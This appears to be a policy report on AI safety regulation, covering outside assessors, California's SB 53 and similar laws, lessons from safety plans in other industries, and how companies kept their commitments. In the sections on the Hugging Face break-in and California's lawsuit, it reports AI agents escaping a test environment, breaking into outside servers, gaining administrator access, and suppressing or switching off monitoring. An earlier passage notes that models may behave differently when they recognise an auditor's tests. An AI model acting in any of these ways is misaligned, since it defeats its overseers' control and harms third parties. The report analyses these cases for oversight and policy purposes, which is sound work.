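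If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have any substantial conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist for this kind of work yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

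Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to, but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. That seems fair. The protections against censorship are better than the access, since Apollo and Transluce can both tell readers how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions.

### Examiners a company can't send home

Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the examiners American regulators station inside the largest banks, and ARI's proposal for government examiners draws on the same model. Bank examiners work for the government, are legally entitled to see the bank's records, and can't be sent away by the bank. METR has none of that authority. However, regulators keep most of the examiners' findings confidential, so the public may learn less from a bank examiner than from METR.

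Good access does not guarantee action either. The Federal Reserve's own review found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it collapsed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had found many of the problems, but their superiors were too slow to make the bank fix them.

The FDA's inspections of trial sites are a closer match for a compliance check. Inspectors compare the data a company submitted with the original patient records, and check whether the researchers followed the trial's protocol. The company can't redact those records. Other FDA staff then decide whether the results justify approving the drug. The FDA therefore makes both judgements, but separately, which is roughly what ARI wants for AI.

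Volkswagen's emissions cheating shows how a company can defeat a check that it can predict. The official test followed a published routine in a laboratory, and the cars' software could recognise it from signs such as speed and steering wheel position. When researchers from West Virginia University measured exhaust on ordinary roads, one Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

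After the researchers published the discrepancy in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It confessed in September 2015, only after American regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models for sale without a proper explanation.

An AI developer that knows the date of its audit could fully staff its monitoring that week. The models might also behave differently if they recognise the auditor's tests. An auditor can avoid both problems by choosing dates at random and reading records of ordinary use, as long as the company doesn't decide which records to hand over.

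## Do required safety plans change what companies do?

California's law has been in force for only eleven months, which is too short to show whether it prevents catastrophes. But food processors, chemical plants and oil companies have had to write their own safety plans for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. The plans seem to have reduced harm in several of these industries, though usually by a small or uncertain amount, and some companies treated them as paperwork.

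### When a required plan suits a hazard

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) argues that requiring plans is most useful when the harm is hard to measure and the companies differ too much, or change too fast, for one set of instructions. If a government can easily measure the harm, it should instead set a limit and let each company decide how to meet it. If the companies all work in much the same way, it can tell them what equipment to install.

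Meat processing meets both conditions. Inspectors can't see or smell Salmonella, laboratory results may arrive after the meat has left the factory, and factories vary widely. The people who run each factory know best where germs are likely to grow there.

AI clearly meets the first condition, since nobody can measure the chance that a model will help start an epidemic. It less clearly meets the second, because there are only a few frontier developers and they train their models in similar ways. But their methods change so quickly that a safeguard written into law could be out of date within a year.

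Safety plans suit hazards that a company understands better than its regulator does, but these plans are hard to check because the company also knows which hazards the regulator will miss. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a company gains little by writing down a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to find, especially if fixing it would be expensive.

### Planning to pollute less

In 1989 Massachusetts passed a law requiring factories that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to work out where the chemicals go and plan how to use less. A state-authorised planner must certify the plan, but the factory can keep it secret and doesn't have to follow it. The state credited the law with at least part of a 41% fall in the use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999, and of an 87% fall in emissions. However, many other New England states also did better than the national average without such a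 law.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, addressed this problem by comparing states. Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, and Bennear followed just over 31,000 factories across the country. Suppose factories without a planning law cut their releases from 100 tons to 80, while factories with one cut them from 100 to 60. The second group's releases would probably have fallen by 20 tons without the law, so only the other 20 tons are attributed to it.

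Factories under planning laws cut their releases by more than other factories and were more likely to change their production to create less pollution. Coglianese later summarised the effect as an extra reduction of about 30% that lasted about six years, which is large for laws that required little more than planning.

Factories pay for the chemicals they waste, so managers who are required to look for waste often find ways to save money. The effect may have faded because a factory can make the easy changes only once. AI developers have less to gain from planning. A test may reveal a flaw that would have embarrassed the company, but stronger security and later releases mostly cost money. The pollution results may therefore overstate what planning alone would achieve in AI.

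The factories also reported their own releases. Bennear calculated in 2008 that up to 40% of the apparent fall in Massachusetts might have come from factories using just under the amount of a chemical that required reporting. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another comparison of state programmes, found that the effect of monitoring-focused programmes depended on whether regulators could verify the reports.

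Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, reviewed plans that governments, trade associations and customers had asked companies to write. They concluded that such plans can help, but that the gains are unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make plans society's main protection against pollution. They describe a study of paper mills in four countries by Robert Kagan and his colleagues, who found managers ranging from "true believers", who did more than the law required, to laggards, who resisted obeying it. A planning law requires little that true believers weren't already doing, and laggards may just fill in the forms.

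### Food, chemicals and oil platforms

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) began requiring hazard plans from meat and poultry plants in the late 1990s. It then found Salmonella about 10% to 60% less often, depending on the product. Illnesses from seven common bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer treat these figures as suggestive, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The USDA had also set limits on Salmonella and E. coli that plants had to meet.

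A rule that began to apply in 2002 similarly required fruit juice makers to write hazard plans and to reduce the most dangerous germ in their juice 100,000-fold. Travis Minor and Matt Parrett estimated in 2017 that the rule prevented about 500 illnesses a year. Neither food rule shows how well plans work without a required level of safety, and the American AI laws require plans without setting one.

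The evidence on chemical plants is weaker. After a leak in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, the United States introduced rules to prevent similar accidents. Since 1992, plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals have had to analyse what could go wrong, write operating procedures and audit themselves every three years. Companies and unions supported the rules, and damage claims in the industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997. But the rules took effect halfway through that period, so they can't explain the whole fall.

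Britain adopted a stricter system after explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in the North Sea in July 1988. A public inquiry led by Lord Cullen recommended that every operator write a safety case. Under regulations passed in 1992, a company may not run an offshore installation until the safety regulator has accepted its safety case.

Britain hasn't had an offshore disaster of that size since, but this is limited evidence that the law helped, because such disasters were already rare. There had been one in about 20 years of production before the law. If the yearly chance had stayed at 1 in 20, there would still have been a 20% chance of having none in the 31 years since the system came fully into force.

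Smaller accidents are more informative. The number of serious oil and gas leaks fell by more than half between the mid-1990s and the early 2010s, although production was also falling and the industry had set its own targets. But when the regulator inspected nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007, it often found that companies had neglected the safety equipment their accepted safety cases relied on.

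### When a plan becomes paperwork

In 2000 and 2001 the USDA reviewed hazard plans in depth at 47 meat and poultry plants and found significant violations at 44. At 42 of them, the company hadn't finished analysing its hazards. The department had inspectors in every plant, but they could judge only whether the plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in its two largest inspection offices thought they might need five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

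The FDA had the opposite problem with fish processors. Its inspectors could review a processor's safety plan, but they visited only once a year and looked at a single product line. About half the time that line wasn't running, so they could check only the records. Three years after the plans became mandatory, most processors still didn't have one that met the requirements.

A plant can have all the required documents and still be dangerous. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured 180. The refinery was subject to the 1992 rules on chemical accidents. The US Chemical Safety Board found a "check the box" mentality among staff, who signed off on safety requirements they hadn't met.

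BP also had a federally approved plan for responding to oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico. It listed walruses among the local wildlife, although none live there, and gave contact details for an expert who had died in 2005. Few people noticed these errors until the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010. Members of Congress then discovered that four other oil companies had nearly identical plans, three of which also mentioned walruses.

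Safety cases can fail in the same way. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They therefore treated the safety case as a formality and missed the danger that leaking fuel could reach a hot pipe.

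AI developers are unlikely to copy irrelevant material from somebody else's plan, because each of the leading companies wrote its own and employs specialists who take the subject seriously. The meat plants' unfinished hazard analyses are a more worrying precedent. SaferAI found a similar gap in nearly all the AI plans it graded, as they lacked a systematic search for unknown risks.

### How AI companies kept their voluntary promises

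Seven companies made promises to the White House in July 2023, and nine more signed them later. In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani graded all sixteen using what the companies had made public. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A company that had excellent security but kept it secret would also score zero, so the grades measure how well outsiders could confirm that a company had kept its promises.

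The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to publish a safety plan by February 2025. METR's review of published plans later in 2025 covered ten of the original sixteen signatories and two companies that had joined after them. xAI published a draft in February and promised a final version within three months, but did not publish it until August.

Google had a safety plan, but in March 2025 it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model about three weeks before publishing any safety report on it. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments. It had labelled the first release experimental, but that does little to excuse the delay, because hundreds of thousands of people can use an experimental model in three weeks.

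OpenAI seems to have broken a promise that would have cost more to keep. In July 2023 it said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling very advanced AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team responsible had never received close to that amount, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month.

In October 2024, Anthropic reported some lapses of its own, including a set of evaluations it had finished three days late. The delay hardly matters, and it's reassuring that Anthropic disclosed the lapses, but nobody outside the company would otherwise have known about them.

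Companies have also kept promises even when doing so was a burden. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI held back Astra. These two cases are the best evidence that an AI safety plan can change what a company does. OpenAI's case is less clear, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before, and the company might have been just as careful without a plan.

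### How the promises changed

A company can also keep its promises by changing them. These were the main revisions in 2025 and 2026:

| Date | Company | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added security levels for each threshold and a section on deceptive models | Stronger |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Required reports on safeguards, but stopped tracking persuasion as a main risk and let itself relax safeguards if a rival lacked them | Mixed |
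| May 2025 | Anthropic | Dropped some company insiders from the attackers that its third-level security had to stop | Weaker |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added harmful manipulation, and reviews before some large internal uses | Stronger |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to pause whatever its rivals did, but added regular risk reports | Weaker on pausing, stronger on disclosure |
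| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Added a new kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels | Stronger |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Set new requirements for models with Critical cyber abilities | Stronger, but after it had built one |

Anthropic made its May 2025 change eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model that needed third-level security. A critic of self-written plans would predict that timing. There may still have been good reasons to drop the requirement to defend against a determined employee with access to the right systems, because doing so is very hard.

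Anthropic's February 2026 revision matters more. The original policy required Anthropic to pause training if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards the company had ready. Under the new one, Anthropic would consider a delay only if it believed both that it was ahead of other developers and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of AI development. In return, it promised a detailed risk report every few months, with outside review in some cases.

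SB 53 had taken effect less than two months earlier. A legal duty to follow a plan gives companies a reason to promise less, but there is no good evidence that this duty motivated Anthropic, which blamed competition and the lack of common rules. Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's requirements and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A promise made only in the voluntary document may not be enforceable under SB 53.

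### The first year of California's law

The law has made it routine for the largest developers to publish a plan and a report with each new model. Its effect on incidents is harder to judge, because incident reports are confidential and the public doesn't know how many the state has received.

The first complaint that a developer had broken its own plan came within six weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity in its safety plan. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said the plan therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

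OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that this one couldn't. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the plan's wording "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. It also admitted having no definitive test of whether a model can work independently for long periods, so it relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement.

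The Midas Project countered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear plan before releasing the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who had read the documents, didn't find them ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

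The Midas Project has the better argument on timing. If a company can wait until it releases a model to decide what its plan means, the plan hardly restricts the release. A court wouldn't have to accept OpenAI's reading, though, and the law's good-faith defence covers misleading statements, not a failure to follow the plan. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called a violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

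The honesty of a company's reports can also be hard to judge. In November 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had already used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research.

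Speed matters because Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes or expects the acceleration. On 10 November, five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations about future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

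METR didn't accuse Anthropic of lying, and an honest forecast about research speed can be wrong. But readers of the August report couldn't have discovered the problem themselves. They learned about it because Anthropic had let METR see internal data, which SB 53 doesn't require.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased prototype in an environment it believed was cut off from the internet. The models found an unknown software flaw, got out, and broke into Hugging Face servers. They were trying to solve a cybersecurity test, according to MyChesCo's *States Press OpenAI Over AI-Driven Security Breach*.

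The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents working together. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. It disclosed the incident on 21 July and said it had shut down and encrypted the prototype, which it had never intended to release.

State officials reacted quickly. On 4 August, a coalition of attorneys general complained in the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had never confirmed that its isolated environment was actually isolated. They urged the company to stop such tests until it could show that they were safe. City & State PA (2026) reported that the coalition also said OpenAI may have broken consumer protection, data-privacy and other laws. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, then issued a subpoena, which he announced in *Attorney General Marshall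 Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). He was able to investigate even though Alabama has no safety plan law.

More disclosures followed in the autumn. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. In November it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. It also told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

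### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from the models it experiments with, and that it missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped.

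The complaint describes other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including on foreign government databases that hold health information. In one case, agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

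The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and a public nuisance law that California has used against makers of lead paint. It doesn't cite SB 53. SB 53 could still matter to the unfair competition claim, because a breach of another law can count as an unlawful practice, but Bonta doesn't present it as a separate ground for the suit.

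The complaint accuses OpenAI of conduct that SB 53 prohibits, alleging that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. Bonta probably sued under older laws instead because they let a judge order a company to change how it tests its models, while SB 53 provides only a fine of up to $1 million per violation for a broken plan. The unfair competition law also allows a fine of up to $2,500 per violation, which could add up to a large sum if a court counted each misled customer separately.

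SB 53 is also a poor fit for the break-in, because the law addresses catastrophic risks and nobody has suggested that the Hugging Face attack came close to a catastrophe. OpenAI may not have had to report it as a critical safety incident, since nobody was hurt and the exception for models that deceive their developer is narrow. The agents that disabled OpenAI's monitoring during ordinary work come closer to meeting that exception.

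SB 53 didn't give the state much evidence. Bonta had to subpoena OpenAI, and he complains that the company responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A law that gave officials the right to see test records and monitoring logs would have helped more than the published plan did.

None of this proves that OpenAI followed its plan. Prosecutors choose the claims that are easiest to win and that bring the most useful remedies, and Bonta could add others. No court has ruled on his allegations.

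OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the break-in, OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He also promised to keep working with the attorney general on industry-wide safety standards.

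OpenAI has disclosed a lot, and some of the most damaging facts in the complaint come from its own reports. If a court punished it severely for those facts, other developers might look less hard for problems. But agents misbehave everywhere, and that doesn't explain why OpenAI failed to check that its test environment was secure, or why a two-and-a-half-day attack came to light only when the victim called or emailed. If every major developer faces the same problem, that is a better argument for testing rules that bind all of them than for dropping the case against one.

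## Should developers be legally bound by the plans they write?

California can already fine a large developer for ignoring its own safety plan, and New York and Illinois will soon be able to. The main argument for such fines is that competition otherwise pushes companies to cut back on safety. Bores writes in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* that no company wants its models to cause harm, but "a race to market punishes ...". In his example, a company tests a model for six months while its rival tests for three, launches first and takes some of the slower company's customers. The slower company then cuts its own testing to three months for its next model, and later to two months and then one.

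### The race as a game

Suppose two companies compete for a market worth $20 billion in profit. If they test their models for the same length of time, they split it evenly. If one tests for three months and the other for six, the faster company gets $14 billion and the slower one $6 billion. Testing for only three months also costs a company an average of $2 billion in repairs and lawsuits, because more of its models fail.

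| | B tests for six months | B tests for three months |
|---|---|---|
| A tests for six months | A $10 billion, B $10 billion | A $6 billion, B $12 billion |
| A tests for three months | A $12 billion, B $6 billion | A $8 billion, B $8 billion |

A earns $2 billion more by cutting its testing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both cut, and each earns $8 billion instead of the $10 billion it would have earned if neither had cut. The table doesn't include harm to anyone else.

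Now suppose that both companies have promised six months of testing, and that breaking the promise costs an average of $3 billion in penalties. If B is careful, A earns $9 billion by cutting its testing and $10 billion by keeping its promise. If B isn't careful, A earns $5 billion by cutting and $6 billion by keeping its promise. Both companies therefore keep testing, pay no penalty, and earn more than if both had cut. The expected penalty has to exceed $2 billion to have this effect, because below that amount cutting still earns more.

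A company might want the law to bind it to its safety plan, as long as its rivals are bound too. According to *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025), Anthropic supported SB 53 because the bill would formalise what leading developers already did, and because companies might otherwise put growth ahead of safety.

The game doesn't include a rival outside the law's reach. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Governor Newsom from OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would gain from rules that burden their American competitors. In the example, a careful A earns $6 billion instead of $8 billion if its rival ignores the law, but a company that writes its own plan can decide how much of that loss to accept.

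Companies could promise careful testing without a law, but they can withdraw a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. People outside the industry can't protect themselves either, because switching to another chatbot wouldn't shield them from an epidemic that the first one helped cause. Insurance would be little help against losses that "could exceed any industry's ability to compensate" (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025).

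Bores says New York has already solved the same problem in cybersecurity. The state has required financial companies to run security programmes since 2017, and it extended data security duties to other businesses in 2019. The attorney general has won cases against companies that fell short, and yet, Bores says, "Wall Street did not relocate to Delaware." This shows that an industry can operate under such a law, but it is weaker evidence that a similar law would prevent AI catastrophes, because data breaches, unlike AI catastrophes, happen often enough for officials to learn which precautions work.

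### Would companies promise less?

In the game, the penalty works only if both companies have promised six months of testing, which neither is required to do. If breaking a promise is expensive, a company's lawyers will want to replace "six months" with "three months" or "appropriate testing". The state laws require a plan to cover testing but don't specify how much testing it must promise.

Akerman, a law firm, calls the Illinois law loosely analogous to securities law, which requires companies to tell investors about their risks and leaves the judgement to the investors. Companies are known for meeting that requirement with long, vague risk sections in their annual reports, partly because a specific statement is easier to sue over. Akerman describes the principle as "buyer beware", but the victims of an AI catastrophe may not have bought anything from the developer.

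Supporters can reply that a strong promise does little if the company drops it under pressure. Suppose a company voluntarily promises six months of testing but gives only half of its models six months and the rest one month, for an average of 3.5 months. A company that legally binds itself to four months and complies does more testing, and outsiders know what to expect. But if the threat of a fine made the company promise only two months, the voluntary plan would be better.

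The objection therefore depends on how much companies weaken their promises, and nobody has measured that. The laws require a company to publish any material change to its plan, with its reasons, within 30 days. This may embarrass a company that weakens a clear promise, but it does little about promises that were vague from the start. This is the hardest objection to binding plans to answer without having someone other than the company set minimum requirements.

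### Paperwork and the environmental review law

Lehane's letter also warned against creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation". Governor Ronald Reagan signed CEQA in 1970. Albergotti writes that the law seemed like a simple way to protect the environment but left the state unable to do much without long legal battles.

The California Environmental Quality Act requires public bodies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. Neighbours, unions and rival businesses can then sue, arguing that the study was incomplete, which often delays the project. Builders of housing and railways have spent years in such cases, and in 2025 California exempted much new urban housing from the law.

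SB 53 has neither of the features that caused this. No official has to approve a model, so there is no approval to hold up, and only the attorney general can sue over a broken plan.

The comparison with the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) is more useful as a warning that a law's scope can expand. In 1972 California's Supreme Court extended CEQA from public projects to private ones that need a permit, which greatly increased the number of projects people could challenge. A future legislature could likewise let anyone sue over an AI safety plan. That possibility is a reason to be careful about adding a right to sue, but a weak reason to oppose the present duty to follow the plans.

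OpenAI has softened its position. In 2025 Lehane asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. In May 2026 he welcomed the stricter Illinois bill, saying that "clear expectations around safety, transparency, incident reporting, and accountability matter", according to ClawdBytes' *Illinois lawmakers just passed America's strongest AI safety bill* (2026).

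Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used several leading AI models to estimate how much paperwork an early version of the RAISE Act would require. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Rinehart is a critic of the bill, and asking chatbots is a rough method. But even 2,810 hours at $200 an hour would cost $562,000, about 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 requires to have a plan. This doesn't include the cost of the safety work itself, which could be far larger, but the company chooses most of that work when it writes the plan.

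Albergotti also quotes a policy analyst at Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, who complained that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". That is true when a company has no plan, but less true when it breaks its plan, since it may have skipped a test or switched off a safeguard. A law that penalized only tangible harm would also not apply until after a catastrophe.

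A more serious worry about binding plans is that staff will fill in forms when they should be looking for dangers, as they did at some meat plants and at BP's Texas City refinery. Voluntary plans can become a formality too, and the failures at those sites are a reason to check that people do what the plan says.

### Small companies and trade secrets

The same $562,000 would be 28% of revenue for a start-up that makes $2 million. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) make this argument in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. They cite a study of Europe's privacy law in which profits fell by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones. They also worry that small developers would spend their limited time on catastrophic risks instead of routine problems that affect more people.

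This is a good argument for exempting small companies, which the three states have done with their $500 million revenue threshold. Perault and Ramaswamy were writing about earlier bills, including a version of the RAISE Act that used a threshold based on training costs.

Publishing a plan could also help competitors or attackers. The state laws let companies redact trade secrets and security details, which addresses most of this objection but makes the plan harder to enforce. If a company redacts its promise to test its filters weekly, journalists and rivals can't notice when it breaks that promise.

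### Can a state make a company publish its views?

American courts treat a duty to publish as a limit on free speech, because a right to speak includes a right not to. What a state has to prove depends on the kind of speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests:

- Strict scrutiny is the default for laws that dictate what someone must say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
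- The *Central Hudson* test applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test is the easiest to pass. It allows a state to require commercial disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome.

The first big AI case concerns another Californian law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, but Judge Jesus Bernal refused to do so in March 2026. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models. He applied the *Central Hudson* test and wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", but not a likelihood, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First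 Amendment* (2026).

xAI has appealed. California told the appeals court in July that the disclosures are "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, also filed a brief arguing that the public needs more openness from AI companies (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)).

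Safety plans are more exposed to this kind of challenge than training data summaries. A summary reports facts, such as the number of documents in a dataset, while a plan includes judgements that experts disagree about, such as the risk that a model will help to start an epidemic. The same appeals court has blocked a Californian law that required online services to "opine on and mitigate the risk" of harm to children. Courts have also struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disputed the danger, which made the warnings controversial.

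California has some good replies. SB 53 lets a company describe its own approach in its own words, and in a 2024 case about social media the appeals court suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies. The duty to follow a plan should also be safer in court than the duty to publish one, because it mainly governs what a company does. If a court struck down the publication requirement, a state might still be able to require companies to file their plans with officials and follow them, but outsiders would have no way to tell when a company broke its plan.

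### One national rule or several state ones?

Only Congress may regulate trade between the states, and courts have long inferred that a state may not burden that trade too heavily. Under the Supreme Court's *Pike* test, a state law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that the RAISE Act is at risk of failing this test, because a developer who trains a model in Seattle and publishes the weights there could become liable when somebody else uses the model in New York.

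The most relevant precedent is a 2023 Supreme Court decision that upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, although most of the farms were in other states. The Court reasoned that farmers could change all their operations, keep separate herds for California or stop selling there. Four justices would have struck the law down, partly because it would raise costs by $290 million to $348 million. At $200 an hour, Rinehart's highest estimate implies that first-year paperwork for five AI developers would cost about $2.8 million, roughly a hundredth of the pork law's cost.

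A developer that publishes its weights can't keep its model out of California, which puts it in a worse position than the farmers. But it can comply everywhere with one plan, and a plan that prevents a catastrophe would benefit Californians along with everyone else. A court would probably uphold the duty for these reasons.

The political argument for preemption is that companies shouldn't have to follow many different state laws. OpenAI (2025) warned that about 1,000 bills in state legislatures could create a patchwork. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides*, an opinion article, warned that California could effectively dictate AI policy for the whole country. These complaints are in some tension, since there would be no patchwork if everyone followed California. For safety plans, the second complaint is more accurate because the three state laws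 are so alike.

As of December 2026, no federal statute overrides these laws. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Creating the task force does not itself displace any state law, as Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already preempt some state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt them.

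A lawsuit can still have an effect before a judge rules on it. In April 2026 xAI challenged Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, using both the free speech and the interstate commerce arguments, and the Justice Department joined the case (Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). Colorado's was the only state AI law that the executive order had singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one in May.

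In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft bill in Congress that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal proposal so far on frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because its preemption was so sweeping.

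The two then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which has been before House committees since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the Californian, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep rules that protect people better than the federal ones. A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, while giving developers a duty of care, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January. This makes Trahan's version more likely to advance.

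The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to write, publish and comply with a plan, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Its sponsors therefore accept that plans should be binding. They disagree with the states mainly about which government should set the rules.

### Would negligence law be enough?

The main alternative is to let companies write whatever plans they like and make them pay damages if they carelessly hurt someone. Nobody would have to define a good plan in advance, and companies that did no harm would face no legal costs.

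Written standards already matter in negligence cases. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat without a working radio lost its cargo in a storm. Most tugs didn't have one either, but the court found the owner negligent because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. A court can ask what a reasonable company would have done, even if the whole industry did less. Kierans and colleagues argue that this gives legal force to voluntary standards, including the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

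A safety plan could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. If five developers monitor their models around the clock and a sixth doesn't, a victim's lawyer can show the jury the other five plans. The lawyer can also use a company's own plan against it, by showing that the company knew about a danger and ignored its own remedy. So companies have a reason to promise less even without a safety plan law.

A company can't pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the most the company can expect to pay is a thousandth of $200 billion, or $200 million. If a precaution costing $500 million a year would remove the danger, society should want it, but the threat of being sued isn't enough to make the company buy it. Insurance doesn't solve this unless insurers can cover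 $2 trillion.

The cause of an epidemic could also be very hard to prove, and a lawsuit can't compensate people who have died.

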